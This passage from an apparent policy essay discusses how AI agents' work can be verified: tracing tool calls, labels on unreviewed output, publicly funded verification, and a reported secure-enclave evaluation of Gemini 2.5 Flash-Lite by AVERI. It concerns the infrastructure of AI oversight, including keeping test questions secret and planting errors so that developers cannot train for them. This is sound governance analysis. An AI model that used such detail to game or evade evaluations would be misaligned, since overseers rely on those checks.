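Open weights also make some evidence easier to get. A company running an open-weight model can save its complete reasoning and read its activations, which the cheapest automated checks require. A careful deployer may therefore be able to review an open-weight agent more thoroughly than one it rents. The maintainers of the software that runs the agent set the defaults, since that software records the tool calls. A few maintainers of popular open-source tools could make tracing normal for many firms that never deal with a large vendor.

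Those firms could still delete the tracing code. Whoever receives an agent's work has more influence over those firms, because the recipient can refuse the work or label it. Chrome's label on unencrypted pages affected site owners without needing their agreement. A code-hosting site could mark changes that no other person had reviewed, and a large buyer could reject invoices without a readable trace. Payment networks are already developing signed records of what a customer authorised.

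A label can also encourage people to do whatever removes it. If a code host marked changes that no human had approved, busy developers would probably approve more of them without reading, as developers did at the company that doubled its output. Labels seem safer for things that software can confirm, such as whether a test ran or a log matches an outside record.

### Paying for verification as a public good

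Firms tend to leave the cost of shared checking tools to each other. Such tools are close to public goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using them. Catalini and colleagues propose that governments treat verification infrastructure and "ground truth" (reliable data on what the right answer is) as public goods.

However, they advise companies to build up their own verified data, because they expect it to become one of the most defensible advantages a firm can have. A firm that followed this advice would be reluctant to share its data, so governments might have to pay for the data or create it themselves, for example by commissioning a large set of realistic invoices with planted errors.

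The example of Let's Encrypt suggests that outside money can provide verification cheaply when software can do the whole check. Let's Encrypt offers only certificates that show control of a web address, because software can verify that by itself. Certificates that also confirm which organisation is behind a site require someone to examine documents, and Let's Encrypt leaves those to commercial sellers. A public service for agents could similarly check whether a trace is complete in form and unaltered, but someone would still have to take the time to decide whether a consultancy's work was worth $45,000.

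Outside review also raises a secrecy problem that no trace format solves. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and an evaluator doesn't want to hand over its test questions, since the developer could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a 2026 test in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tried a way around this problem with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from the previous year.

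Google and AVERI used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. They first approved the code that would run there. The encrypted model and questions then entered the enclave, the model answered, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's parameters hidden from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

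AVERI still had to trust Google in part. Google's engineers couldn't rebuild the whole model from open components, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect, and Google's own services confirmed that the enclave was genuine. The model fitted on a single chip, and the designers haven't yet shown that the method works for larger models, which need many chips.

The technical report on the test puts the extra computing at under 5%, based on measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review cost more, but those costs are mostly upfront, so the cost per test should fall if evaluators reuse the same contracts and software. The method could also hide the errors that a regulator might plant to test reviewers, so that a company couldn't train for them.

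AVERI took no payment for the audit. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that to fund audits on a larger scale, companies could pay into a common pool, or each could pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor. The industry would pay under either arrangement, but auditors would have less reason to please the companies they examine. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will greatly increase demand for audits. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.
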